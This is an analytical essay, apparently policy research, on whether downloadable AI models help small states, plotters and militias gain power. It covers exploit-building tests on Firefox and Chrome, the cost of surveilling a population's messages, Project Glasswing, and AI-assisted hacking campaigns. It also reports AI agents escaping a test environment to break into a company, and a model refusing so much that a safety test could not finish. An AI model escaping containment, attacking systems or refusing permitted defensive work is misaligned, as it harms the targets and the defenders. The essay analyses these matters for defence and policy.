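A small fleet is enough for some of the most dangerous tasks. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, which any organised group could afford. Breaking into a network would take further steps, but at this price the lack of a data centre is unlikely to stop an attacker.

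Reading a population's messages also takes little computing power. Suppose one million adults each send 50 messages a day, with 40 tokens in each. A model would have to read two billion tokens a day. At the measured rate, one GB200 chip handles almost 400 million a day, so the work would take the capacity of about five chips, fewer than are needed just to hold Kimi K3 in memory. Even at SemiAnalysis' highest rental price, $0.16 per million tokens, it would cost $320 a day.

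The measured rate comes from programming work, in which a model can reuse much of what it has already read, so new messages might take ten times as much computing. That would still require only about 50 chips. For a billion adults, the same calculation gives 5,000 to 50,000 chips, which a large state could afford. Continuous video would require much more processing, but a ruler could use small specialised programs to recognise faces and save the large model for conversations that look suspicious.

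Automating an economy would take far more copies. In a country with five million workers, half of them at desks, 46,000 copies would work about 9% as many hours as the desk workers do. If only one token in a hundred were output, the share would be below 1%. Physical work would also need robots. Military research would face similar limits, because AI researchers need computing power for simulations and for training new systems, as well as laboratories and test ranges. A rival with 60 times as many copies could test many designs for each one the small state tried.

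### Routes to power with few chips

An actor with good models but few chips is mostly limited to routes to power that involve a small number of targets. A faction could break into the phones of a few dozen judges and commanders, choose which officers to approach, or send forged orders on the night of a coup. A president could replace the analysts and auditors most likely to expose him. Armed drones could also operate without a large data centre if each ran a small model on its own computer, though someone would have to build or buy them.

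Plotters may also need a large fleet only briefly. Renting 5,000 chips for a week would cost about $1.9 million at the specialised cloud companies' price and $4.9 million at Spheron's. Getting that many quickly could be difficult when chips are scarce, and the provider might ask what they were for. Still, a group with a few million dollars could temporarily have as much AI labour as the state in the example, and it could prepare the operation on a single server beforehand.

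Keeping power would be harder. A ruler with few chips could watch his citizens closely but would still depend on them to run power stations, hospitals and ports, so a general strike could threaten him. He would also lack the AI labour to outpace other countries in economic growth or arms production. Foreign governments with larger fleets could resist him if they wanted to.

At any given level of capability, this shortage may not last. If better software and smaller models tripled the number of equally capable copies each chip could run every year, the state's 5,000 chips would run about 1.2 million copies after three years. Those copies would work more hours than all the country's desk workers. The leading developer would benefit equally, so the state would be no closer to global dominance, but its ruler could need far fewer officials.

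## Tests of older models against current defences

A shortage of chips won't prevent an attack that costs $1,000, so protection has to come from better defences. Defenders may have an advantage because a downloaded model is usually some months behind the frontier. In that time, a software company or a health agency may have used newer models to fix the weaknesses that the older one could exploit. A few tests now show how well this works.

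### The Firefox experiment

Firefox's code is public, so anyone can see the fix for a flaw while users are still running the vulnerable version. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model, could take advantage of that interval. AISI's simulated network had no defenders, whereas Firefox's maker, Mozilla, works hard to protect the browser.

The researchers gave GLM-5.3 information about one release of Firefox and access to the code changes published since. The model had to build an exploit, a working attack on a flaw, that could read a file on the computer of anyone who opened a particular web page. It did this for all six releases between September 17 and October 26, at roughly $1,000 each. Each exploit took 12 to 48 hours, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian account of the test.

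Besides the published fixes, the model needed a way past the barrier that isolates a web page from the rest of the computer, and each time it used the same undisclosed flaw. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27. Because all six attacks depended on that flaw, they are weaker evidence than six independent successes would be.

A similar attempt on Google's Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed, but that does not show that Chrome is safe from the model. In a test described by Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 built a Chrome exploit for $20.40 and 20 minutes of a person's attention, though it started from two known flaws. Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* notes that Epoch AI prepared the environment and set the conditions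 in advance, so the result does not mean anyone could repeat it. A real attacker would also have to get the victim to open the page, and then avoid detection.

Even so, the result is discouraging for defenders, because few had prepared as thoroughly as Mozilla. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes fixing 271 flaws that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had found. The company fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 alone, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Yet an open-weight model six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking found a serious flaw that autumn. Mozilla may have introduced the flaw after the spring search, but if so, one search with a better model gives only temporary protection.

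Mozilla's response is to plan to avoid publishing fixes for different layers of defence at the same time, as Thomas explains in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*. An attacker who learns of one flaw from a fix would then have fewer clues to the second flaw needed to complete the attack. This approach does not depend on having a better model.

The best closed model had done comparable work earlier. Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview built exploits from eight of 18 Firefox fixes. The first was ready within an hour of the fix appearing, 18 days before the release that contained it. The model also produced eight exploits that gave full control of a Windows computer, for about $2,000 each. The tasks differed from Epoch AI's, but by October an attacker with a downloaded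 model was paying similar prices.

Criminals already use AI in this way against easier targets. In November Google described a server running software that compared old and new versions of popular website programs, wrote attacks and launched them at sites that had not installed the fixes, without a person approving each step. The server also held data stolen from victims. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, some of the models ran on the operator's own computers, so no AI company could have cut off access to them.

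### What happens as both sides invest more

In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe analysed how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recounts their finding that, in cybersecurity, extra investment tends to help the attacker when overall investment is low and the defender when it is high.

A simple example shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find a share x of them, independently of each other. The defender fixes a share f of the flaws it finds. The attacker can then use

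100 × x × (1 − f × x)

flaws. In the table, 14% is roughly the share of reported serious flaws that open-source developers had fixed by May 2026 in the early weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws before attackers do.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | If it fixes half | If it fixes 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
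| 50% | 25.0 | 37.5 | 46.5 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 49.5 | 78.7 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 50.0 | 85.3 |

If the defender fixes everything it finds, the attacker's opportunities first grow and then almost disappear as both sides get better at searching, which is the pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe describe. But this decline happens only if the defender fixes more than half of what it finds. Otherwise, the attacker's opportunities keep growing.

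The same is true when the defender has the better model. If the attacker's older model finds 50 of every 100 flaws and the defender's newer one finds 90, the attacker is left with 5 when the defender promptly repairs everything it finds. If the defender repairs only 14% of what it finds, the attacker is left with 44. Being better at finding flaws therefore does little for an organisation that is slow to repair them.

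Mozilla expects defenders to benefit in the end if flaws become cheap to find. Attackers have benefited from flaws that automated tools missed but people could find, because an attacker can spend many months of costly human work on a single flaw. If machines can find all of these flaws, a software maker can find and fix them first. That is plausible for a company with Mozilla's engineers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cautions that this outcome depends on defenders investing. A provincial court or an electoral commission with two technicians may install fixes late or not at all, however good the models that found the flaws.

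The balance between attack and defence differs in other fields. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion, more troops help the attacker at first, because the defender cannot cover the whole border, but help the defender once it can. Pilz and colleagues say missiles probably favour attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study that found attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and adds that AI may increase it.

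Whether publishing information helps attackers or defenders also depends on the field. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Swire's argument that open software code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to hide anyway and publicity prompts people to fix them. An army, by contrast, would learn little from outsiders by publishing a map of its minefields. The Firefox experiment weakens Swire's case, at least for the days between a fix becoming visible and users receiving it.

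### Novices in a biology laboratory

If biology favours attackers, the spread of models that know a great deal about viruses would seem especially dangerous, though an attacker also has to do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with that work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the best models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 people had the internet alone.

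Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together imitate producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus commonly used in gene therapy. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. On the main measure, completing the three central tasks, four people with AI succeeded (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant.

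The AI group did better in some other respects. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also generally got further through the steps of each task. When the researchers pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could have reduced people's chances of success by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

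The trial could easily have missed a real benefit because so few people completed the central tasks. At the observed success rates, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them. The researchers also supplied a laboratory and materials, which a hostile group would have to obtain. The models' safety classifiers were off, so blocked requests are unlikely to explain the result. A better explanation may be that the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and that some skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

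Models as good as those in the trial probably became downloadable between late 2025 and spring 2026, if the usual lag of four to eight months applied. The trial is therefore some evidence that models of that standard did not give beginners the skills of virologists. It is much weaker evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer, or about beginners using the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

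### The preparation window

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the preparation window before a frontier capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". She argues that governments should make the most of it instead of trying to stop dangerous capabilities from ever spreading.

Toner's argument depends on what a government is trying to control. The most advanced models need huge data centres, which officials can watch. But a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, gets cheaper every year, so officials trying to restrict it have to watch more and more people. She compares this with a world in which nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to examine everyone with a large plot of land.

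She suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a large attack. For biological threats, she suggests measures such as stockpiling protective equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued similarly in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), which urged societies to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread, because controlling its spread gets harder as the number of developers grows.

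Developers can lengthen the window by delaying open releases, and testers by spotting dangerous capabilities earlier. Toner admits that this may fail if AI advances very fast and several new threats arrive together. A new technique might also suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking, leaving no window.

She limits her argument to fixed capabilities and excludes the race to build the most advanced models. A country can use the window to prepare for a militia that has last year's model, but it has no comparable window against a leading developer or state that seeks global dominance, because each new model renews the leader's advantage.

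### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing was the programme behind the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic began it in April 2026 because the company expected other developers to match the model's hacking skills soon. The programme had about 50 partners by May, and Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that about 150 more joined later, from over 15 countries and from sectors such as power, water and healthcare.

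After one month, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also searched over 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows what had happened by May 22 to the flaws the model rated as serious.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| The model reported a serious flaw | 6,202 |
| People had checked the report | 1,752 |
| The check confirmed a serious flaw | 1,094 |
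| Anthropic had told the developers about a serious flaw | 530 |
| The developers had fixed it | 75 |

Some developers asked for reports before anyone had checked them, so the 530 include flaws that only the model had rated serious. Fixing a serious flaw took two weeks on average. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some of them asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies fixed their own code much faster. In three weeks, users of another Anthropic product fixed over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on general sale.

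In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check its claims. Anthropic responds to the first objection in its own report, saying that developers customarily have 90 days before a flaw becomes public and that many of the flaws were still within that period. Later evidence gives more support to the second objection. Anthropic went on to claim 421 fixes, but VulnCheck found that the company's public records did not add up to that number. One list contained 82 flaws with official identification numbers and another only 70. Some fixes never get such a number, so the true total may be higher than either.

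By one measure, the defenders' head start lasted less than five months. On a test of building attacks on part of Chrome, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Anthropic's figures in Kumari. Axios reported that Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. Z.ai then published the weights in late August, about 143 days after Glasswing's partners got access to Mythos Preview.

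Even in the best case, 143 days leaves little time to fix a flaw. Suppose Anthropic reported one on the first day, April 7, and the developer took the customary 90 days to publish a fix. Users could install it from July 6. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* cites an industry report in which the median time to finish installing fixes was 43 days in 2025, up from 32. At that pace, half of organisations would have installed the fix by August 18, about ten days before anyone could download GLM-5.3. The other half would still be exposed on August 18, as would almost everyone affected by a flaw that Anthropic reported in June.

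### Hugging Face's open model

Most organisations were outside Glasswing and needed another way to get a capable model. Hugging Face faced this problem in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into its systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j says that Hugging Face turned to open models because it could not access sufficiently capable frontier ones.

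Refusals can be another obstacle for defenders, who have to analyse attacks and may ask a model for much the same help as an attacker would. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the test. A model that helps attackers may also be easier for defenders to use. A defender's model also has to read files left by an intruder, which may contain instructions meant to take control of the model. When CAISI tried publicly available attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, none succeeded.

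Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls that overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. His objection is strong for most organisations. Hugging Face had engineers who could deploy a large model in an emergency, and its case does not show how much the model contributed to the defence. The case does show that diffusion can help a defender whom the leading developers have left out, even when the attacker comes from one of those developers.

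### From a break-in to control of a country

None of these tests measures a seizure of power. A browser test can show only whether plotters would get, for example, the files of 30 army commanders. The plotters might learn from those files who is discontented and who is open to blackmail, but they would still need people to obey them and hold the capital. Researchers could study part of this, for example by running an exercise to see how many officers act on forged orders.

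An exploit also works only until somebody repairs the flaw. That may be long enough to steal documents or disrupt a parliament for a night, but technicians may restore the network within a week, and anyone who had seized power would still have to govern the country. An older model could help them monitor officials or do some of the officials' work, but tests of hacking or laboratory skill do not measure how well it would do either.

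The hacking tests also cover only attackers who start outside the system. A president who wants to stay in office unlawfully already controls the interior ministry's computers and can order its staff to hand over its files. If a programme like Glasswing gave that ministry early access to a better model, this would protect the ministry from foreign hackers but would not limit the president's access.

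## What governments and armed groups did with technologies that spread

Rulers have had facial recognition, one kind of AI, for more than a decade, so researchers can check whether it made them safer. They can also study what happened when spyware and armed drones spread from a few producers to dozens of states, and when drones reached rebels. These technologies can do far less than a language model, but most of their buyers could not have developed them, just as mid-tier actors that download a model could not have developed it.

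### Facial recognition and protest in China

The most detailed evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines news records of 9,267 local protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. In 28,023 of those contracts, police or other security agencies bought from companies that make facial-recognition software. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

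Police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A standard deviation is a measure of typical variation. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs. A government that needs fewer officers on the street has fewer people who might refuse to act against a crowd.

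It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy these systems where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. The economists got around this with the weather. When people are protesting somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder or rain affect whether residents of another city protest too. The economists used 18 weather measurements to predict unrest in each prefecture, then checked whether the same weather produced less of it where police already had more AI. With everything measured in standard deviations, the result was roughly

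effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × A,

where A is how far the police's stock of AI was above the average. In a prefecture with an average stock, the effect was 0.92. One standard deviation higher, it was 0.69, or a quarter less. Where police had bought both AI and cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone did not effectively suppress unrest.

AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference, which is evidence against the idea that technically advanced cities simply have fewer protests. But because only the weather was random, prefectures with more police AI may have differed in other ways that the tests missed. In some versions of the analysis, the central result passed only a lenient threshold for statistical significance. The data also cover local unrest rather than attempts to overthrow the government, and they come from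 a country with a very large security apparatus. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Zhan and Chen (2025) found that intrusive digital monitoring in China may even backfire by arousing public resistance.

Even so, the study supports the idea of a performance ceiling in surveillance, because the systems, all at least six years old by 2026, appear to have helped the police.

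The purchases also helped the suppliers. In the two years after its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

### Surveillance systems sold abroad

In a later paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same economists, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), collected 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021 in which companies from 36 countries sold surveillance AI to buyers in 136. China had the most export deals, 250, and the United States had 215. After allowing for its exports of other advanced technologies, such as robots, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a given autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such tendency.

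The timing of purchases abroad resembles the pattern inside China. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, the chance that the country bought Chinese surveillance AI that year rose by seven to ten percentage points. The chance did not rise in the years before the unrest, and mature democracies did not respond to unrest this way.

Election quality also declined in countries that bought Chinese systems during periods of high unrest, as judged by a measure that includes harassment of the opposition and media bias. The economists do not conclude that the systems caused the decline. A ruler determined to stay in office may buy cameras, import weapons and rig elections at about the same time. Elections also worsened in autocracies and weak democracies that bought American systems during unrest, though that estimate is less certain. The buyer's intentions may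 therefore matter more than which country sold the system.

One comparison comes closer to measuring whether rulers kept power. Among autocracies and weak democracies, one of the 21 that imported an above-median amount of Chinese AI in years of high unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. Beraja and colleagues warn that the sample is small. If the six transitions had been distributed at random among the 44 countries, there would have been about an 11% chance of one or none occurring in the heavy importers.

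Carter and Carter (2025) make a stronger case for cause and effect in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*. They examined 153 projects by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion. For each country that received a large enough project, they used similarly governed countries without Huawei projects to estimate how much digital repression it would have had without the project, then compared this estimate with experts' ratings of its digital repression.

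In autocracies, all four measured kinds of repression increased. The table gives each increase as a share of the average difference between autocracies and democracies.

| Form of digital repression | Average increase | Increase after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking websites and other online content | 20–25% | nearly 25% |
| Shutting down the internet | 20–25% | about 35% |
| Monitoring social media | 20–25% | nearly 20% |
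| Arresting people for what they post | about 10% | about 11% |

In democracies, the effects were small and inconsistent, around 3% of the difference. Neither general growth in internet access nor other Chinese aid had the same effect as Huawei's projects in autocracies. However, the ratings are expert judgements, and many contracts are secret. The researchers often could not tell whether a project consisted of cameras, a telephone network or training, so their results apply only partly to AI.

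Carter and Carter found that autocracies were no more likely than democracies to receive Huawei projects, after accounting for population, income and earlier Chinese aid. This differs from the trade study's finding but need not contradict it, because most of Huawei's projects involved general communications equipment that any government might want, while facial recognition has narrower uses.

What happened after governments bought the technology depended heavily on who could stop them. In Costa Rica, a democracy and one of Huawei's largest customers, the president set up a unit that gathered confidential personal data from other agencies. In 2020 prosecutors raided his offices, senior officials resigned, and he closed the unit. In Uganda, police put spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, a musician and leading opponent of President Yoweri Museveni. They could not access his encrypted messages,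 so they asked Huawei engineers who shared their office for help.

### Whether the buyers stayed in power

Digital repression targets popular pressure, which has become the most common threat to autocrats. In sub-Saharan Africa, coups and assassinations accounted for 70% of autocrats' departures between 1960 and 1989, according to figures that Carter and Carter cite. Between 1990 and 2021 they accounted for 25%, while elections, term limits, revolts and other popular pressure accounted for 68%. A system that identifies protest leaders might therefore keep a ruler in office for years, even if it did nothing about disloyal generals.

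Nobody has yet shown that imported surveillance technology helps governments stay in power. Carter and Carter leave open whether Huawei's projects reduced protests, coups or the collapse of regimes. In Zambia, security forces used Huawei's technology to track journalists under President Edward Lungu, but he lost the 2021 election and left office. A University of Chicago thesis, *Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), argues that researchers have substantially overstated how far China exports digital repression.

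More recent evidence shows how widely governments have bought these systems but does not measure what they gained. In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, published a survey of 11 African countries whose governments had together spent more than $2 billion on surveillance. Nyabiage reported in the South China Morning Post that Chinese companies had supplied all 11 and Chinese banks had provided credit. Wairagala Wakabi, one of the survey's editors, says in CIVICUS's *African Governments Are Using “smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent* (2026) that there is no compelling evidence that the systems reduced crime in any of the countries.

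Wakabi, a digital rights campaigner, says Uganda and Zimbabwe use facial recognition to identify protesters and follow them after protests end, and that Mozambique has reportedly put cameras in areas where the opposition is strong. He also says people who expect to be recognised are less willing to protest. He gives no figures for any of these effects in the interview. If he is right, surveillance could help a ruler without leading to a single arrest, and researchers who counted arrests would miss that.

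### Spyware that weak states bought

Uganda's police needed outside help with phone hacking, which an industry now sells. Commercial spyware lets a government read a person's messages and switch on the phone's microphone without training its own hackers. In *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (2023), Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot of the Carnegie Endowment counted at least 74 governments, 44 autocracies and 30 democracies, that had bought spyware or tools for extracting data from phones since 2011. Companies based in Israel or connected to it had supplied 56 of the 74. In 2024 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, mapped 435 companies, investors and other participants in the spyware market across 42 countries.

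The number of buyers does not measure how much spyware helped them. Poland's Law and Justice government used Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, against targets including Krzysztof Brejza, who headed the opposition's 2019 election campaign. Law and Justice won that election but lost its majority in 2023, and the next parliament opened an inquiry. As in Costa Rica, a government with intrusive tools still had to answer to other institutions.

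NSO says it sells its Pegasus spyware only to governments, which can use it against opponents who cannot legally buy it. A government's opponents could also use an open-weight model with strong hacking skills, because anyone could download it. A spyware company can also stop supporting a customer who embarrasses it, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

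### Armed drones and who wins

Drones spread to both governments and their opponents. In 2019 the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli with the help of Chinese-made drones supplied by the United Arab Emirates. Turkey sent its own Bayraktar TB2 drones to the government in Tripoli, along with air defences and military advisers, and by June 2020 the attack had failed. In late 2021 Ethiopia's government used foreign drones against Tigrayan forces that were advancing towards the capital, and the forces then retreated. Many observers considered the drones a major reason for both outcomes.

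*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) disputes such accounts, drawing on the fighting in western Libya, the Syrian civil war and Azerbaijan's defeat of Armenia in 2020. Drones were vulnerable to air defences and electronic jamming, and worked well only as part of a force that could find targets and suppress those defences. On this reading, Turkey's other support mattered as much as its drones. These wars came before small, cheap drones became a mass weapon in Ukraine, so the argument applies best to larger models like the TB2.

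Rebels have had mixed results with small drones. Islamic State dropped grenades from modified hobby drones during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, but still lost the city. In Myanmar, armed groups used commercial drones in an offensive that took many army positions in late 2023. The army then obtained more drones and jamming equipment and retook some towns. The Syrian rebels who overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 also used armed drones, but his army was demoralised and his foreign allies were weakened or busy elsewhere, so it is hard to show that the rebels needed the drones to win.

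In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016) thought the drones of the time would have little effect on wars between states but could matter considerably for counterterrorism and for authoritarian rulers' control at home. Azerbaijan's victory in 2020 suggests they underestimated the effect on wars between states. Their point about control at home fits the view that a technology too weak to change the balance between countries may still be strong enough to use against domestic opponents.

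### Money, organisation and skill

Many armies that could buy a new weapon use it badly or not at all. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains this with adoption-capacity theory. A new way of fighting spreads slowly if each unit is expensive and has no civilian use, or if armed forces have to reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers require both money and extensive reorganisation, so few navies operate them. Suicide bombing costs very little, and many younger groups adopted it, but older organisations with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA, mostly did not.

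How much a mid-tier actor must spend and reorganise to adopt AI depends on the use. An intelligence service that already breaks into phones could use a downloaded model in one department and change little elsewhere. An army that wanted AI to plan operations and direct units would have to change its chain of command, training and supply, and senior officers might resist because they would lose influence. A coup needs only a few parts of the state to change. Horowitz's theory also suggests that a young militia or a small group of plotters may adopt AI faster than the large ministry it opposes.

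Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that countries rise more by spreading a general-purpose technology such as electricity through many industries than by inventing it first or dominating one new industry. This spread can take decades and requires large numbers of ordinary engineers. In Ding's account, the United States overtook Britain partly because it trained enough mechanical engineers to spread machine production, even though Germany led in the science-based chemical industry. A country with the best AI model might therefore fail to dominate the world if its factories and hospitals are slow to use it. Because the theory concerns whole economies, it provides much less reassurance about a local seizure of power, for which the security service may be the only institution that needs to adopt AI.

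### Copying weapons and copying models

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), explain why advanced weapons have become difficult to copy. Before the First World War, Germany could build modern battleships soon after Britain did. A modern fighter aircraft has far more parts that must work together. Much of the knowledge needed to build one comes from the experience of engineers and companies, including trial and error in the factory, and stolen drawings do not include all of it. China struggled for years to make jet engines as good as American ones, despite spying on foreign manufacturers and spending heavily.

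Model weights are different, because a copied file includes the results of the developer's trial and error. The Gillis' argument still applies to training the next model, building the chips to run it, and combining AI with other systems. Software that recognises tanks is useful to an army only if its drones, radios and artillery can act on the information in time.

### When AI supplies the expertise

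All these theories assume that skilled people are scarce, but a capable model might do part of the experts' work. Uganda's police used Huawei engineers to get into Bobi Wine's messages. An AI agent that could do this would make the police less dependent on a foreign company, and fewer outsiders would know about the operation. It could also have helped governments that bought surveillance tools but struggled to use them. Feldstein documented several such governments in earlier work cited by Carter and Carter.

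The evidence so far is stronger for work on computers than for physical work. GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on Firefox, whereas the beginners in the biology trial were no more likely to complete the central tasks with AI than without it. A model can write instructions for maintaining a drone, but someone still has to recognise a badly fitted part.

AI may make up for a lack of skill sooner than it overcomes organisational resistance. A model can draft a plan to merge two rival intelligence services, but it cannot make their chiefs share informers. If AI were good enough to do the staff's jobs, a ruler could replace them instead of persuading them to change. This could make Horowitz's organisational barrier much lower in the later stages. The ruler would still need trusted people to install the systems and remove the old staff, who would have a strong reason to act first.

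### What hackers and security services have done with AI

The most ambitious case of state-linked misuse that Anthropic had described by the end of 2025 involved its own closed model, Claude. That November, the company said that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, people stepped in at a few important decisions, and a small number of the attacks succeeded. Some of the passwords Claude reported finding did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

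A criminal had used Claude earlier that year to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demand money to keep it private. Anthropic attributed much of the work to a single operator, which is some evidence that AI reduces the number of people an operation needs. The company closed the accounts in both cases, but only after the attackers had done damage.

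In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that it linked, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence. On a victim's computer, the malware prompted Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model to write commands for collecting files. The hackers reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, so Hugging Face could in principle have cut them off. This was not possible in the criminal case that Google described in November 2026, where the models were self-hosted.

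Users can also combine closed and open-weight models. In February 2025 OpenAI closed accounts that had used ChatGPT to improve the code of a tool for monitoring posts about Chinese politics and protests on Western social media. The operators said they were sending the results to Chinese authorities. The tool appeared to run on Meta's Llama, an open-weight model, so closing the accounts could not disable it.

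These reports do not show whether people misuse closed or open models more often. Misuse of a downloaded model often goes unseen until it reaches a victim's machine, so the reports probably miss more of it. Attackers also had good reason to prefer closed models when these were more capable. As open-weight models improve, more of the misuse may happen where no company can detect it.

The reported operations were mostly spying, theft and monitoring, which states and criminals did before AI. None of the operations described here was an attempt to seize power. But a group preparing a coup would also want to read officials' messages and monitor public opinion, and would try to do so without attracting attention.

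### When incumbents gained and when challengers did

Of the three technologies, surveillance AI and spyware mostly served people already in power. Companies sold them largely to governments, and they were much more useful to a buyer with police, identity records and legal authority. Drones served governments but also helped their challengers, because many were ordinary consumer goods that a small group could learn to fly. They helped challengers most when the opposing army was weak or slow to respond, and challengers lost some of that advantage once governments obtained jammers and their own drones.

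A ministry and a rebel group can both get a downloadable model, just as both can get a consumer drone. For surveillance, though, the model is much more like facial recognition, because the ministry can connect it to cameras, tax files and telephone records that its opponents do not have. Open release may therefore help challengers more in hacking and small-unit fighting than in monitoring a population.

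Courts, prosecutors and competitive elections limited what some governments, such as those of Costa Rica and Poland, could do with their new tools. These checks depended on officials who could investigate the government and voters who could remove it. Facial recognition did little to replace those officials, but AI that can do administrative and police work could replace some of them. We may therefore underestimate how much a determined ruler could gain from AI in the later stages if we judge by earlier technologies.
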